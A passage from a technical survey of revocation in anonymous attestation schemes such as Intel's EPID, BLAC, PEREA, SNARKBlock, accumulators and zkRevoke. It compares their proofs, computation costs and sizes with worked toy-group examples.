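The same method does not work for the signature revocation list, because its entries come from signatures with random bases. The manager cannot convert them to a common base, since computing B_I^(f_i) from B_i and K_i without knowing f_i is also believed to be infeasible. If chips signed with a common base instead, every signature by a chip would contain the same K, and its signatures could be linked. Because the bases have to be random, a chip must do a complete comparison for each listed signature.

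### The Camenisch–Shoup proof

Camenisch and the cryptographer Victor Shoup found another way to prove that two tags contain different secrets. Brickell and Li adopted it in their 2010 scheme. This method uses the quotient of the two values that the 2007 protocol compares.

If the chip did not make the listed signature, B_i^f divided by K_i is some element other than 1. The chip cannot reveal this quotient, because it would repeat in every signature just as B_i^f does. It therefore picks a random exponent r and sends

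C = (B_i^f / K_i)^r.

The verifier checks that C ≠ 1. A revoked chip has B_i^f = K_i, so its quotient is 1 and C equals 1 whatever r it chooses.

For the entry (3, 12), the chip with f = 7 has the quotient 2/12, which is 4 modulo 23 because 12 · 4 = 48 leaves remainder 2. With r = 3 it sends C = 18, and with r = 5 it sends C = 12. The chip with f = 4 has the quotient 12/12 = 1, so it can only send C = 1, whatever r is.

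The chip also has to prove that it formed C correctly. A direct proof would involve the product of two secrets, f and r, which a Schnorr-style proof does not handle well. Camenisch and Shoup avoid this by giving the product its own name. The chip proves that it knows two exponents α and β for which

- C = B_i^α · K_i^(−β)
- 1 = B^α · K^(−β)

An honest chip uses α = f·r and β = r. The equation with 1 on the left holds only if α = β·f, where f is the secret in the new tag. Substituting this into the equation for C gives C = (B_i^f / K_i)^β. If C is not 1, then B_i^f / K_i is not 1 either, so the chip's secret differs from the one used to make the listed signature.

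This proof is zero-knowledge against a verifier that picks its challenges honestly, with no condition on the entry's secret. The group has prime order, so a random power of any element other than 1 is a random element of the group. C therefore reveals nothing about the ratio between f and f_i, and anyone could simulate it by picking a random element. The anonymity of the whole 2010 scheme still depends on DDH, because each signature also contains the tag (B, K).

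Brickell and Li knew of this proof in 2007 and acknowledged that it was zero-knowledge and about as fast as theirs for a single entry. They preferred their own because it handled many entries together better. The benefit was largest for the issuer revocation list, where they reported a saving of about 73 per cent over separate proofs. The 2010 scheme has no issuer list, so by then there was less reason to use their older protocol.

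### The form used in Intel's software

The 2010 scheme replaces the large numbers of the 2007 version with points on elliptic curves, which give the same security with much shorter keys. The issuer's certificate relies on a pairing, an operation e that takes one element from each of two groups and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab).

Pairings are useful for checking certificates, but a pairing that accepted two elements from the group containing the tags would make every signature linkable. Anyone could take two tags, (B₁, K₁) and (B₂, K₂), and compare e(B₁, K₂) with e(K₁, B₂), which would be equal exactly when the tags contained the same secret. Brickell and Li therefore put the tags in a separate group, G3, in which DDH is hard. G3 has the same order as the groups used for the certificate, so a chip can use the same secret f in its certificate and its tags.

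Intel's software followed this design in EPID 1.1 but later moved the tags to a different group. Intel's *SigRlEntry Struct Reference* (2016), from version 2.0 of its EPID development kit, defines both halves of a list entry as elements of G1, one of the two groups from which the pairing takes its inputs. This is safe only if the pairing's other input must come from a different group and nobody can efficiently convert elements of G1 into elements of that group.

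The software makes one proof of non-revocation at a time. According to Intel's *nr_prove.c File Reference*, the function takes the message, the basic signature with the new tag, and a single list entry, so for a list of 50 entries the program calls it 50 times and attaches 50 proofs. The 2010 paper also describes a signature as a basic part followed by a separate proof for each entry, although Brickell and Li mention that a chip could batch the proofs to save work.

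Intel's *Epid11NrProof Struct Reference* lists what one such proof contains in EPID 1.1:

| Field | Type | Probable role in the Camenisch–Shoup proof |
|---|---|---|
| T | An element of G3 | The blinded quotient C |
| c | A 256-bit integer | The challenge from the hash function |
| smu | An integer below the group order | The response for one of the exponents α and β |
| snu | An integer below the group order | The response for the other exponent |

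The last column is a fairly safe inference from the fields in the reference, which does not give the equations behind them. The structure has four fields, which match the C, challenge and two responses that the Camenisch–Shoup proof needs. The 2007 protocol would need three group elements (U, V and W) for each entry. The 2010 paper also specifies the Camenisch–Shoup proof.

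## Why the cost grows with every entry

Proving non-revocation for one entry takes little work, but the chip can reuse almost none of that work for the next entry, because each listed signature has its own random base. Signing time, signature size and the size of the list the chip must receive therefore all grow in proportion to the number of entries.

### Counting exponentiations

Exponentiation accounts for nearly all of the work. To calculate B^f, a chip repeatedly squares a running result and multiplies it by B wherever the binary form of f has a 1. For a 208-bit exponent, this takes about 207 squarings and 100 multiplications by B, all on 1,632-bit numbers in the 2007 scheme.

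For each entry, the chip computes U, V, W and an R value for each of the three, which takes six exponentiations. It computes R_K, the R value for its new tag, only once, so Brickell and Li put the chip's work at 6n + 1 exponentiations for n entries. The verifier recovers each R value by multiplying two powers, as in B_i^(s_x) · U^(−c), and needs 6n + 2 exponentiations. An issuer revocation list with n₃ entries adds about 2n₃ exponentiations for each side.

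These counts omit two steps. Before signing, the chip computes B_i^f for each entry to check whether it has been revoked, which adds one exponentiation per entry. It could skip this step by comparing V and W before sending them. The verifier must also check that U, V and W belong to the group of order q. The simplest way is to raise each to the power q, which adds three exponentiations per entry and brings the verifier's total to about 9n.

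For the pairing-based scheme of 2010, Brickell and Li count three exponentiations per entry for the chip and two for the verifier. The counts come from the Camenisch–Shoup proof, in which the chip computes three values, C and an R value for each of the two equations, and the verifier recovers the two R values. If the chip batches the proofs, it needs two exponentiations per entry and the verifier needs one.

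The improvement over 2007 is smaller than it looks. The 2010 figures count a product such as B_i^α · K_i^(−β) as one exponentiation, which is reasonable because a computer can compute both powers in one pass and share the squarings. Counted the same way, the 2007 verifier needs only 3n + 1 exponentiations. The chip still needs 6n + 1, because each value it computes is a single power. Without batching, the newer proof halves the chip's work and reduces the verifier's by a third.

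With an empty list, a chip in the 2010 scheme signs with four exponentiations, and the verifier checks the signature with three exponentiations and a pairing. A list of ten entries, the length that Brickell and Li use when they compare their scheme with a competitor, raises the chip's count from 4 to 34. (The time rises somewhat less steeply, because one of the original four takes place in the group that contains the pairing's outputs, where exponentiation is slower.)

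### The size of the proof and the list

In the 2007 scheme, the proof for one entry contains three group elements (U, V and W) of 1,632 bits each and one 208-bit response, for a total of 5,104 bits, or 638 bytes. The chip must also receive the entry itself, whose two group elements take up 408 bytes. The rest of the signature is about 2,800 bytes, so the proofs take up more space than the rest once the list has five entries.

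Elliptic curves make the proofs, list entries and signatures shorter. In version 1.1 of Intel's software, a proof is one 64-byte curve point and three 32-byte numbers, or 160 bytes in total. A list entry is two points, or 128 bytes. According to Intel's *BasicSignature Struct Reference*, the fixed part of a version 2.0 signature has three points and five numbers, or 352 bytes. Intel's *EpidSignature Struct Reference* adds two four-byte fields for the list's version and length, which brings the total to 360 bytes. If version 2.0 uses the same proof layout as 1.1, a signature with n entries takes 360 + 160n bytes, and the proofs make up more than half of it once the list has three entries.

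The 2010 paper gives 257 bytes for the fixed part at the same security level. The sizes differ because the software stores both coordinates of each point, while the paper's figure assumes one coordinate and one extra bit. Storing points in that shorter form would reduce a proof from 160 bytes to 129.

The table shows how these quantities grow. The exponentiation counts cover only the chip's proofs of non-revocation, without batching, and the last two columns give sizes from Intel's software.

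| Entries | Exponentiations, 2007 | Proofs, 2007 | List, 2007 | Exponentiations, 2010 | Proofs, Intel | List, Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 6.4 kB | 4.1 kB | 30 | 1.6 kB | 1.3 kB |
| 200 | 1,201 | 128 kB | 82 kB | 600 | 32 kB | 26 kB |
| 1,000 | 6,001 | 638 kB | 408 kB | 3,000 | 160 kB | 128 kB |
| 10,000 | 60,001 | 6.4 MB | 4.1 MB | 30,000 | 1.6 MB | 1.3 MB |

A chip that kept its copy of the list could skip the download until the manager published a new version, but it would still need new proofs for each signature.

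### From counts to seconds

Brickell and Li's 2007 and 2010 papers give operation counts but no measured times, so the time depends on how fast a chip can exponentiate. Suppose a small security chip needs 10 milliseconds for each exponentiation. With the 2010 scheme, it would take 6 seconds for a list of 200 entries and 5 minutes for a list of 10,000. A fast server processor that needs 0.1 milliseconds would take 0.06 seconds and 3 seconds for the same lists. These speeds are only illustrative, but they show that a list the server processor handles with little delay could make a small chip unusable.

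The chip can do much of this work in advance. None of the exponentiations depends on the message or the verifier's nonce, which the chip uses only when it computes the hash. A chip that already has the current list could prepare its values while idle, then answer a challenge with one hash and some simple arithmetic. This makes the response faster but doesn't reduce the total work, because the chip can use each set of values only once. Using the same random numbers for two challenges would reveal its key. A new list entry would also need new values, although the chip could keep those it had prepared for older entries.

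### What has to happen inside the chip

A security chip usually sits inside a much faster computer, called the host. *On the Design and Implementation of an Efficient DAA Scheme*, by Chen, Page and Smart (2009), describes the usual division of labour, in which the chip provides security and the host provides computing power and storage. Brickell and Li say that the host can take over part of the proof in EPID, as in DAA, but they leave out the details.

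In the 2007 protocol, the chip must keep f secret, even from the host, along with b, the random number that masks f in the response s_f = b + c·f. Anyone who learned b could calculate f, because c and s_f are part of the signature. The chip must therefore compute W = U^f and R_W = U^b itself for each entry. The host can compute U, V and their two R values, because these depend only on the disguising exponent x and its mask. For n entries, the chip computes 2n + 1 exponentiations and the host computes 4n.

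The host can then recognise the chip. It knows x, so it can recover B_i^f from W, and this value is the same every time. Brickell and Li accept this because a corrupted host can break anonymity anyway, by attaching an identifier to every message the chip sends. The host still cannot learn the key, which is what matters.

To protect the key, the chip has to check every U the host supplies. In the toy group, a malicious host could send U = 5, which is not one of the eleven elements. The chip with f = 7 would return 5^7 = 17. Raising 17 to the power 11 gives 22, which is −1 modulo 23. An even f would give 1, so the host would learn that f is odd. In the full-size group of the 2007 scheme, similar queries could reveal the remainder of f after division by other small numbers. Testing each U requires one more exponentiation per entry, so the chip would do half of the original work instead of a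 third. On an elliptic curve of prime order, the chip only has to check that the point satisfies the curve's equation, which is quick.

Intel's software does not appear to use such a split. *Implementation Notes*, part of the documentation for the EPID development kit, tells developers to run all the signing code in a trusted environment because it handles the private key. In SGX this mattered less than it would in a separate security chip, because the quoting enclave ran on the computer's main processor.

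### Who pays for an entry

Each new entry adds computation and data to every attestation by the other chips in the group, while the revoked chip can no longer attest. In a group of one million chips that each attest once a day, one new entry under the 2010 scheme adds three million exponentiations a day for the chips and two million for the verifiers. It also adds a total of 160 MB a day to the signatures, and the chips have to receive another 128 MB a day unless they keep copies of the list.

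To add an entry, the revocation manager only has to check one signature and publish 128 bytes, and the verifier that reported the signature does only its share of the later checks. Nothing in the scheme makes either of them weigh the benefit of excluding one chip against the extra work for all the others. Intel's pruning rules remove some unnecessary entries but don't limit the number of necessary ones.

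An entry on the private-key revocation list adds no work for the chips, because the verifier never sends them the list, and their signatures stay the same size. Each entry is one 32-byte number, according to the documentation page *PrivRl Struct Reference*. The verifier performs one exponentiation per entry for each signature it receives. Brickell and Li note that batch verification, which checks many equations together, can speed this up considerably.

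For a busy verifier, though, both lists can require a lot of computation. Suppose a server checks 1,000 attestations a second against a signature revocation list of 200 entries. In the 2010 scheme, this takes 400,000 exponentiations a second. If each takes 0.1 milliseconds, they would occupy 40 processor cores. A private-key revocation list of the same length would occupy 20 cores without batch verification. *PEREA*, which proposes a competing revocation scheme, treats the server's work as the bottleneck of EPID for this reason. Whether the server or the chip reaches its limit first depends on the application, but a server's operator can add processors as demand grows, while the owner of a slow chip usually has to wait for it to finish.

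### Is revocation rare?

Brickell and Li acknowledge that their method looks inefficient but argue that it is practical because hardware attacks do not scale, so revocation will be rare. They present this as an estimate and give no figures for how often attackers extract keys. In their conclusion, they call the scheme efficient "if revocation list is small".

Jeudy and Sanders take nearly the opposite view and call revocation "a very common process in practice". People lose their devices or have them stolen, change address or employer, and break the rules of the services they use.

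Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the credential stands for. If a signature only proves that a chip is genuine, theft and a change of employer are irrelevant, and Brickell and Li's estimate is at least plausible. If the credential stands for a person, these events are routine. The 2007 paper itself proposed EPID for driving licences. In its airport example, an agent sends the licence two lists, one of lost or compromised licences and one of people wanted by the police. Both lists would probably be long, and the licence proves that it is on neither.

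Brickell and Li had a partial solution for these cases. If the holder has been revoked but the chip is still intact, the verifier can trust the chip to check the list. The chip compares its secret with the entries and, if it finds no match, signs a statement that it is not on the list, instead of producing a proof for each entry. For a list of tags from signatures, this takes one exponentiation per entry instead of six. For a list of joining records, which all use the same base, it takes one exponentiation in total, however long the list is. Brickell and Li expected most licence revocations to be of the second kind, for instance because a licence had expired.

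This leaves only compromised chips for the signature-based list, which considerably strengthens the rarity argument. But the faster check works only while the chip remains intact. A revoked holder who extracts the key can sign the statement with his own software, and the verifier cannot tell that it is false. The manager would then have to notice and move the entry to the signature-based list. By 2010, Brickell and Li had narrowed their claim, leaving the use of EPID as a general method of anonymous authentication to future work on more efficient revocation.

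Even for hardware, a low revocation rate can still produce a long list. If attackers extract the keys of one chip in a thousand, the list has about ten entries for a group of 10,000 chips and about a thousand for a group of one million. The SGX groups had millions of machines. Entries also accumulate over the years.

Group-wide updates like Intel's in SGX give the estimate some support, because they deal with flaws in a whole generation of chips and leave only isolated thefts for the list. The rarity argument is convincing for modest groups of well-protected chips that prove only that they are genuine, but it is weak for very large groups and for credentials that represent people. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Efficient Verifier-Local Revocation for Subscription System* (2018), Kumar, Li and colleagues considered existing schemes impractical once the list exceeded a relatively modest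 size.

### Dividing chips into smaller groups

Besides relying on revocations being rare, Brickell and Li had a first remedy of limiting the size of the group, since a chip has to prove non-revocation only against its own group's list. In their example, a group has 10,000 chips and the manager revokes at most 2 per cent of them, so the list has at most 200 entries. By the counts above, a chip facing 200 entries would perform 1,201 exponentiations and send 128 kB of proofs in the 2007 scheme, or 600 exponentiations and 32 kB with the newer proof and Intel's data format.

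The limit of 200 holds only if each revoked chip has only one entry. If the manager listed three signatures from each of the 200 chips, the list would have 600 entries.

Smaller groups help a great deal because a larger group has both more entries on its list and more chips that must produce a proof for each entry. If one million chips formed a single group, with 2 per cent revoked and one entry each, the list would have 20,000 entries. If every chip attested once, they would produce about 20 billion proofs. In a hundred groups of 10,000, the same chips would produce about 200 million. The total grows with the square of the number of chips in a single group, but only in proportion to the number of chips when group size is fixed.

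In return, the verifier has to keep a public key and two revocation lists for each group, and find out which group a chip belongs to before it can send the right list. Learning the group also reveals more about the chip, and this loss of privacy limits how small the groups can reasonably be.

The 2 per cent is an average, and an individual group can exceed it. If the issuer forms groups by model, as Intel did by processor type and security version, the chips in a group share the same weaknesses, so one group's list may fill while others stay empty. Assigning chips of different models to groups at random would spread the entries more evenly, but the issuer could no longer use a group to mark one model as out of date.

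### Moving to a new group

The second remedy, moving the unrevoked chips into a new group with an empty list, limits how long entries can accumulate. Brickell and Li again suggest a threshold of 2 per cent of the group. If entries arrive at a steady rate, the list grows evenly from zero to the threshold before each move, so on average a chip proves non-revocation against half the threshold number of entries.

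The computation is manageable. In the example, 9,800 unrevoked chips each prove non-revocation against 200 entries. With the 2010 scheme, the issuer performs about 3.9 million exponentiations to check these proofs. At 0.1 milliseconds per exponentiation, this would take one fast processor six or seven minutes. Each chip makes one more proof against the full list and goes through the joining protocol, but its next attestation involves an empty list. A chip that attests often will almost immediately save as much computation as these extra steps took.

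The security proofs for both schemes assume that the issuer admits chips one at a time, which is slow for a large group. At one second per chip, admitting 9,800 chips would take less than three hours, but admitting a million would take more than eleven days. Brickell and Li mention techniques for admitting several chips at once, with some loss of efficiency.

Every chip also has to contact the issuer, and some will not do so for a long time. A computer may spend a year in storage or run on a network without internet access. If verifiers stop accepting the old group, they exclude these chips even though nobody has revoked them. If verifiers continue to accept it, its remaining chips still have to prove non-revocation against the full list, and verifiers have to maintain both groups in the meantime.

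A percentage threshold also does little to limit the size of the proofs in a large group. Two per cent of a million chips is 20,000 entries, so by the time the issuer acted, each chip would be sending 3.2 MB of proofs with every signature. For large groups, the issuer would have to set the threshold as a number of entries, which larger groups would reach more often. If one chip in a thousand were compromised each year, a group of 10,000 would reach a threshold of 200 entries in about twenty years, and a group of one million in about ten weeks.

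Jeudy and Sanders describe replacing every key in a system as a universal but very cumbersome method, justified by a serious breach but not for routine revocation. Intel seems to have taken a similar view, since it expects in its documentation that whole groups will rarely be revoked.

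## Classical schemes that shorten the proof or move the work

Smaller groups and regular moves to new groups keep the list short, but each entry still requires as much work as before. Several other schemes change the proof itself, so that each entry requires less work or a different party does it. All are classical, meaning that a large quantum computer could break them.

### Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials

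Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials (BLAC) appeared in 2007, independently of EPID, and has nearly the same design. It was meant to let websites such as Wikipedia block an anonymous vandal without anyone learning the vandal's identity (Tsang, Au and colleagues, *BLAC*, 2010).

A user's device takes the chip's role. It picks a random serial number, hashes it with the verifier's name to get the base B, and sends the serial number and K = B^f. The result is an EPID tag whose base anyone can recompute. To exclude the device, the verifier copies the tag onto its own list. The verifier can block a user for any reason, without a revocation manager or physical evidence. Because the base depends on the verifier's name, verifiers do not share entries by default, though the scheme can allow it.

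In BLAC, the chip makes a Camenisch–Shoup proof for every entry. For a list of n entries, the 2011 version of *PEREA* counts 2n + 1 exponentiations for the chip and n + 1 for the verifier, plus a few fixed operations. Brickell and Li's 2010 EPID scheme needs about the same if the chip batches its proofs, so BLAC saves no work over EPID. BLAC is useful here mainly because its designers measured its running time.

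The 2008 version of *PEREA* reports an early test in which a list of 1,600 entries took the verifier 1.68 seconds and required 431.8 kB of communication per attestation. The 2011 version assumes longer keys and a laptop with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor. For 10,000 entries, it estimates 67.8 seconds for the verifier and 135.5 seconds for the chip, based on multiplying the operation counts by the measured time for each operation.

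BLAC also lets a verifier set a threshold d and exclude only users with at least d entries on the list. This makes sense for misbehavior on a website but less so for an extracted key, where one genuine entry is reason enough to exclude the chip.

### One group element per entry

Olivier Sanders of the French telecoms company Orange found a way to send much less data per entry. His US patent, *Methods and devices for authentication and verification of non-revocation* (Sanders, 2026), keeps EPID's tags and list entries but replaces the proof.

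For each entry (B_i, K_i), the chip hashes the entry's position together with a string specific to this attestation, such as part of the signature. This gives a number a_i, which anyone can recompute. The chip then sends a single group element:

C_i = (B_i^(a_i) · K_i)^(1/(a_i + f))

(The patent also puts a known constant in the exponent, which is 1 here.)

If the chip made the listed signature, K_i = B_i^f and the product in brackets is B_i^(a_i + f). Raising this to the outer exponent gives B_i. A chip with any other secret gets a different element, so the verifier rejects the signature if C_i = B_i.

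With the entry (3, 12) from the toy group, whose maker has the secret 4, the values are as follows.

| Secret of the signing chip | a | B^a · K | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 16 | 6 | C ≠ 3, accepted |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 3 | C = 3, rejected |
| 7 | 5 | 18 | 18 | C ≠ 3, accepted |
| 4 | 5 | 18 | 3 | C = 3, rejected |

The honest chip sends 6 in one signature and 18 in the next, while the revoked chip can only send 3.

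The chip must also prove that it used the same secret as in its new tag. The formula rearranges to C_i^f = B_i^(a_i) · K_i · C_i^(−a_i), in which the secret f is the only unknown. This is an ordinary Schnorr statement, so one response for f can cover the new tag and every entry on the list. Because the disguise is public, the proof avoids the further responses, at least one per entry, that the older proofs need for a secret disguise.

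Sanders puts the best earlier technique, which uses proofs like those of 2007, at three group elements, or about 894 bits, per entry. At that size, the new method's single element takes about 298 bits, or 37 bytes, which reduces the data for 10,000 entries from 1.1 MB to about 0.37 MB. Intel's later format already has only one curve point per entry, but it adds three numbers that the new method would remove.

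The saving is mostly in proof size. With a plain Schnorr proof, the chip would still need about two exponentiations per entry and the verifier about one, the same as with batching. The patent gives the typical list length as several tens of thousands of entries, and at 30,000 entries even the shorter proof exceeds 1 MB.

The new proof also needs a stronger assumption than DDH. It uses an expression with the secret f in the denominator of an exponent, known as the Dodis–Yampolskiy function, and privacy requires that the function's outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know f. Jeudy and Sanders report that Sanders used this function in an EPID scheme published in 2022. The chip must also never use the same string twice with the same list, because it would send the same C_i again and become traceable.

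### One combined proof for the whole list

A SNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and checking it takes far less time than repeating the computation. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) applies such proofs to blocklists like BLAC's, where one tag from an anonymous session is enough to block the user who made it.

The chip divides the list into chunks and proves for each chunk that the chip's secret produced none of the tags there. It then combines the chunk proofs into one, which also shows that they all use the same hidden secret. Otherwise, a blocked chip could use a different secret for the chunk that contains its own tag.

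The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If the list grows from 1,000 entries to a million, the part of the work that depends on the list roughly doubles, whereas in EPID it would increase a thousandfold. The chip can also keep its chunk proofs and make new ones only for the chunks that change when the manager appends entries to the list.

The chip still has to process every entry at least once, inside a kind of proof that takes much more computation than a few exponentiations. A laptop or a phone may be able to do this, but a small security chip would probably have to leave the work to its host, which would then learn the secret.

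Removing entries is also a problem in SNARKBlock. *ShadowBlock* (2025), which proposes a successor, reports that removing a single entry forces all remaining users to make new proofs, and that the total time grows with the square of the list's length. An issuer using SNARKBlock might therefore do better to keep the entries whose keys it has recovered, although Intel's rule is to prune them.

### A window of recent tickets

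In PEREA, from the same group as BLAC, each signature contains a ticket, a random prime number with no mathematical connection to the chip's secret. The chip keeps a queue of the tickets from its last K attestations, plus one for the next, and proves that none of the K old tickets is on the verifier's list, so it never compares its secret with the list.

1. The chip fetches the list and looks for its own old tickets. If it finds one, it stops.
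2. It reveals the newest ticket in its queue, which the verifier has never seen and may want to list later.
3. It drops the oldest ticket, adds a new random one, and sends the updated queue in sealed form.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that the verifier signed its old queue last time, that none of the K old tickets is on the list, and that it updated the queue correctly.
5. The verifier signs the sealed queue for the next attestation.

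The signature on the queue stops a blocked chip from inventing a clean history.

The verifier keeps the proof in step 4 short by compressing its list into one number, called an accumulator. It computes V = g^(t₁ · t₂ · … · t_n) modulo N, where t₁ to t_n are the listed tickets and N is the product of two large primes that only the verifier knows.

Suppose the list contains the tickets 3 and 5, so V = g^15. Because 15 = 2 · 7 + 1, a chip with ticket 7 can write V = (g^2)^7 · g. In general, a chip with ticket t proves that it knows a witness, which is a pair of values a and d for which V^a = d^t · g. For the chip with ticket 7, a = 1 and d = g^2.

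A chip with the listed ticket 5 has no such witness. If V^a equaled d^5 · g, then g would equal (g^(3a)/d)^5, and the chip would have found a fifth root of g modulo N, which nobody knows how to do feasibly without the two primes. The check takes the same time whether the accumulator contains two tickets or 20,000, so the verifier's work depends only on K.

The table compares PEREA with BLAC. The first row has 2008 measurements from a 2 GHz laptop using one processor thread. The other rows have the 2011 estimates, which assume a modulus of about 4,600 bits instead of 1,024. PEREA's times are for K = 10 unless the table gives another value, and the chip's times assume it has not updated its witnesses for any entry on the list.

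| Entries | Verifier, BLAC | Verifier, PEREA | Chip, BLAC | Chip, PEREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2.9 s | 0.05 s (K = 5), 0.16 s (K = 30) | Less than PEREA | 5.9 s |
| 10,000 | 67.8 s | 4.4 s | 2.3 min | About 75 min |
| 20,000 | 135.5 s | 4.4 s | 4.5 min | About 2.5 h |

On the 2011 figures, BLAC's verifier takes just under 7 milliseconds per entry, so PEREA is faster for the verifier only when the list has more than about 600 entries. For the 200 entries in Brickell and Li's example group, PEREA would be about three times slower.

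The chip takes a long time because each new entry changes V, and the chip must then update all K witnesses. It can spread this work by updating once a day. If only 400 of 20,000 entries are new, an attestation takes a little over three minutes, less than with BLAC. The chip's host could do the updates, but it would have to know the chip's past tickets.

PEREA cannot revoke a chip for something it did long ago. Once the chip has attested K more times, the ticket from that act has left its queue, and listing it has no effect. The designers therefore combine PEREA with a limit on how often each user may attest. If it takes an hour to notice vandalism on a website and K is 10, a user can attest once every six minutes on average, which is acceptable for editing an encyclopedia.

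It is much less acceptable for the stolen content key in Brickell and Li's example. If investigators needed 30 days to find the ripper, each chip could attest only once every three days. Without the limit, a thief could push the ticket out of the queue in minutes. Covering a year of daily attestations would require a larger window of K = 365, and by the operation count in the 2011 paper, the verifier would then need about two and a half minutes per attestation.

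The queue also belongs to the one verifier that signs it, so other verifiers cannot use its entries. According to the 2008 paper, a verifier must finish one chip's proof before it challenges the next chip, because the proof is not secure when several run at the same time.

On the other hand, PEREA would handle copied keys better than EPID, because the verifier accepts each ticket only once. If a thief copies a chip's secret and its queue, whichever of the thief and the chip attests first uses up the next ticket, and the verifier refuses the other. If the thief is first, the owner would learn from the refusal that something was wrong.

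### Accumulators and the missing identifier

Most accumulator schemes are simpler than PEREA. The issuer gives each chip a permanent identifier when it joins and combines the identifiers of either all valid chips or all revoked ones into a single number, the accumulator. The chip then proves, without revealing its identifier, that the identifier is in the accumulator of valid chips or is not in the accumulator of revoked ones. The chip makes only one such proof, so neither the proof's size nor the time to check it depends on how many chips the issuer has revoked.

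To revoke a chip, however, the issuer has to know which identifier to add or remove. A suspicious EPID signature contains only a tag, and adding that tag to the accumulator would not revoke the chip, because the chip never uses the same tag again. PEREA avoids this problem by making the chip keep its recent tickets.

Older schemes had the chip encrypt its identifier for a trusted authority and include the result in each signature. A verifier with a complaint sent the encrypted identifier to the authority, which decrypted it. Jeudy and Sanders explain that a service provider has only an anonymous credential, so it cannot revoke anyone without help from an authority that can trace signatures. Brickell and Li refused to give anyone this power to trace signatures.

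If the issuer knows the secret f, it can use the private-key revocation list instead. An accumulator would therefore be most useful in place of the 2007 scheme's issuer revocation list, where the issuer already knows which chip to exclude.

Accumulators also require chips to keep their witnesses up to date. Suppose the issuer adds 11 to the accumulator that contains 3 and 5, so that V becomes g^165. The old witness for 7, with a = 1 and d = g^2, no longer works. The new one is a = 2 and d = g^47, because 2 · 165 = 47 · 7 + 1. The chip can calculate it from the old witness and the number 11 without knowing the two primes. But it has to do so for every change, so a chip that has spent a year in storage must process a year of changes before it can attest.

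Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues (*zkRevoke*, 2026) measured these costs for IRMA, a deployed credential system that accumulates valid credentials. They simulated one million credentials, of which the issuer revoked 1 per cent over a year, or about 27 a day, and ran the tests on a desktop with a 12-core Apple M4 Pro processor.

Updating the witness and making one proof took 8 milliseconds. The proof was 1,831 bytes, whereas 10,000 entries in Intel's EPID format require 1.6 MB of proofs. Witness updates took about 70 per cent of the holder's computing time. Over 26 days of daily proofs, the holder sent and received about 85 kB, or 415 kB if the issuer kept repeating old updates for holders who had been offline. These are small amounts for a phone, and an accumulator is the better choice when the issuer knows whom it wants to revoke.

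### A blacklist of daily tokens

Manimaran and colleagues propose a scheme, also called zkRevoke, that uses no accumulator. It is for digital credentials such as employee IDs, and revoking one credential creates no extra work for the holders of the others.

The issuer puts a secret random number, called the seed, into each credential. The scheme divides time into periods, which last one day in the tests, and a credential's token for each day is a hash of its seed and the date. Each morning the issuer computes that day's tokens for all revoked credentials and publishes them. To use a credential, the holder sends the day's token with a proof that it was computed from a seed the issuer signed. The verifier checks the proof and looks the token up in the list.

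The proof is 164 bytes however many credentials the issuer has revoked. Generating it took 32 milliseconds on the same Apple computer, about ten times as long as generating an IRMA proof without the witness update. Verifying it was about six times faster than in IRMA. The holder must store at least 88 kB of parameters, which could matter on a small chip. The issuer must replace the whole list every day, and at 32 bytes per token, a list of 10,000 revoked credentials takes up 320 kB.

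A holder can also give the verifier tokens for several future days at once. Tokens for 26 days take up about 4 kB. The verifier can then check each day whether the issuer has revoked the credential, without contacting the holder again. EPID's signature revocation list has no equivalent, and a similar method would solve the problem of the chip that attests once and keeps its session open for a month.

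The scheme offers weaker privacy because a credential has the same token all day, so two verifiers that see it on the same day can link the visits. The designers suggest giving each credential several seeds and using a different one with each verifier, but every revoked credential then adds several tokens to the list. Their main privacy goal was only that a verifier should not be able to find out, once the agreed days are over, whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

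As designed, zkRevoke cannot revoke a credential from a signature alone. If a verifier blacklists Monday's token, the entry is useless on Tuesday, when the same credential has a new token. An issuer that has kept all the seeds could compute Monday's token for each of its million credentials and revoke the one that matches. This is a small job for a server, but the same method lets the issuer trace every token that a verifier shows it, which makes the issuer an opening authority.

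If the chip instead chose the seed and hid it from the issuer, as an EPID chip does with f, it would have to prove, for each listed token, that its own seed and that token's date give a different hash. In zkRevoke, the statement to prove is made up of about 9,300 basic equations, called constraints, and each extra hash adds about 660. A list of 1,000 tokens would make the statement about 70 times larger, and the proving work would again grow with every entry.

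### Costs and requirements compared

In the table, n is the number of entries on the list, K is the number of recent attestations in PEREA's window, and m is the number of entries added since the chip last updated its witnesses. The table shows how sizes and amounts of work grow, leaving out fixed overhead and the time to download and search the list.

| Scheme | Proof size | Chip's work | Verifier's work | Updates between attestations | Is a signature enough to revoke its maker? |
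|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPID, 2010 | n (160 bytes per entry in Intel's format) | n | n | None | Yes |
| BLAC | n | n | n | None | Yes |
| Sanders's patent | n (about 37 bytes per entry) | n | n | None | Yes |
| SNARKBlock | log n | n at first, then mainly the changed chunks | log n | New proofs for changed chunks | Yes |
| PEREA | K | K · m | K | K witnesses for each new entry | Yes, if the verifier lists it within the window |
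| Accumulator of identifiers | Constant (1,831 bytes in IRMA) | m | Constant | One witness for each change | No, the issuer needs the identifier |
| zkRevoke | Constant (164 bytes per day covered) | Constant | Constant | None for the chip, but the issuer replaces the list daily | No, the issuer needs the seed |

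## Quantum-resistant schemes and the size of their proofs

EPID's security depends on nobody being able to recover f from the tag K = B^f. A large quantum computer could do this quickly with Shor's 1994 algorithm. Quantum-resistant schemes therefore need a different kind of tag, and so far their proofs of non-revocation are much larger than EPID's.

### How a quantum computer would break a tag

Shor's algorithm finds hidden repetitions in the values of a function, such as F(x, y) = B^x · K^y for a tag (B, K). Adding f to x and subtracting 1 from y does not change the value of F, because B^f · K^(−1) = 1. In the toy group, the tag (4, 8) gives F(0, 1) = 8 and F(7, 0) = 4^7 = 8, and the step from the first input to the second, (7, −1), contains the secret 7. In a large group, finding such a step is feasible for a quantum computer but not for an ordinary one.

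An attacker who knew f could sign in the chip's name and recognise all its past signatures, so signatures made anonymously today could be linked years later. The issuer's key depends on the same kind of problem, so the attacker could also admit his own chips.

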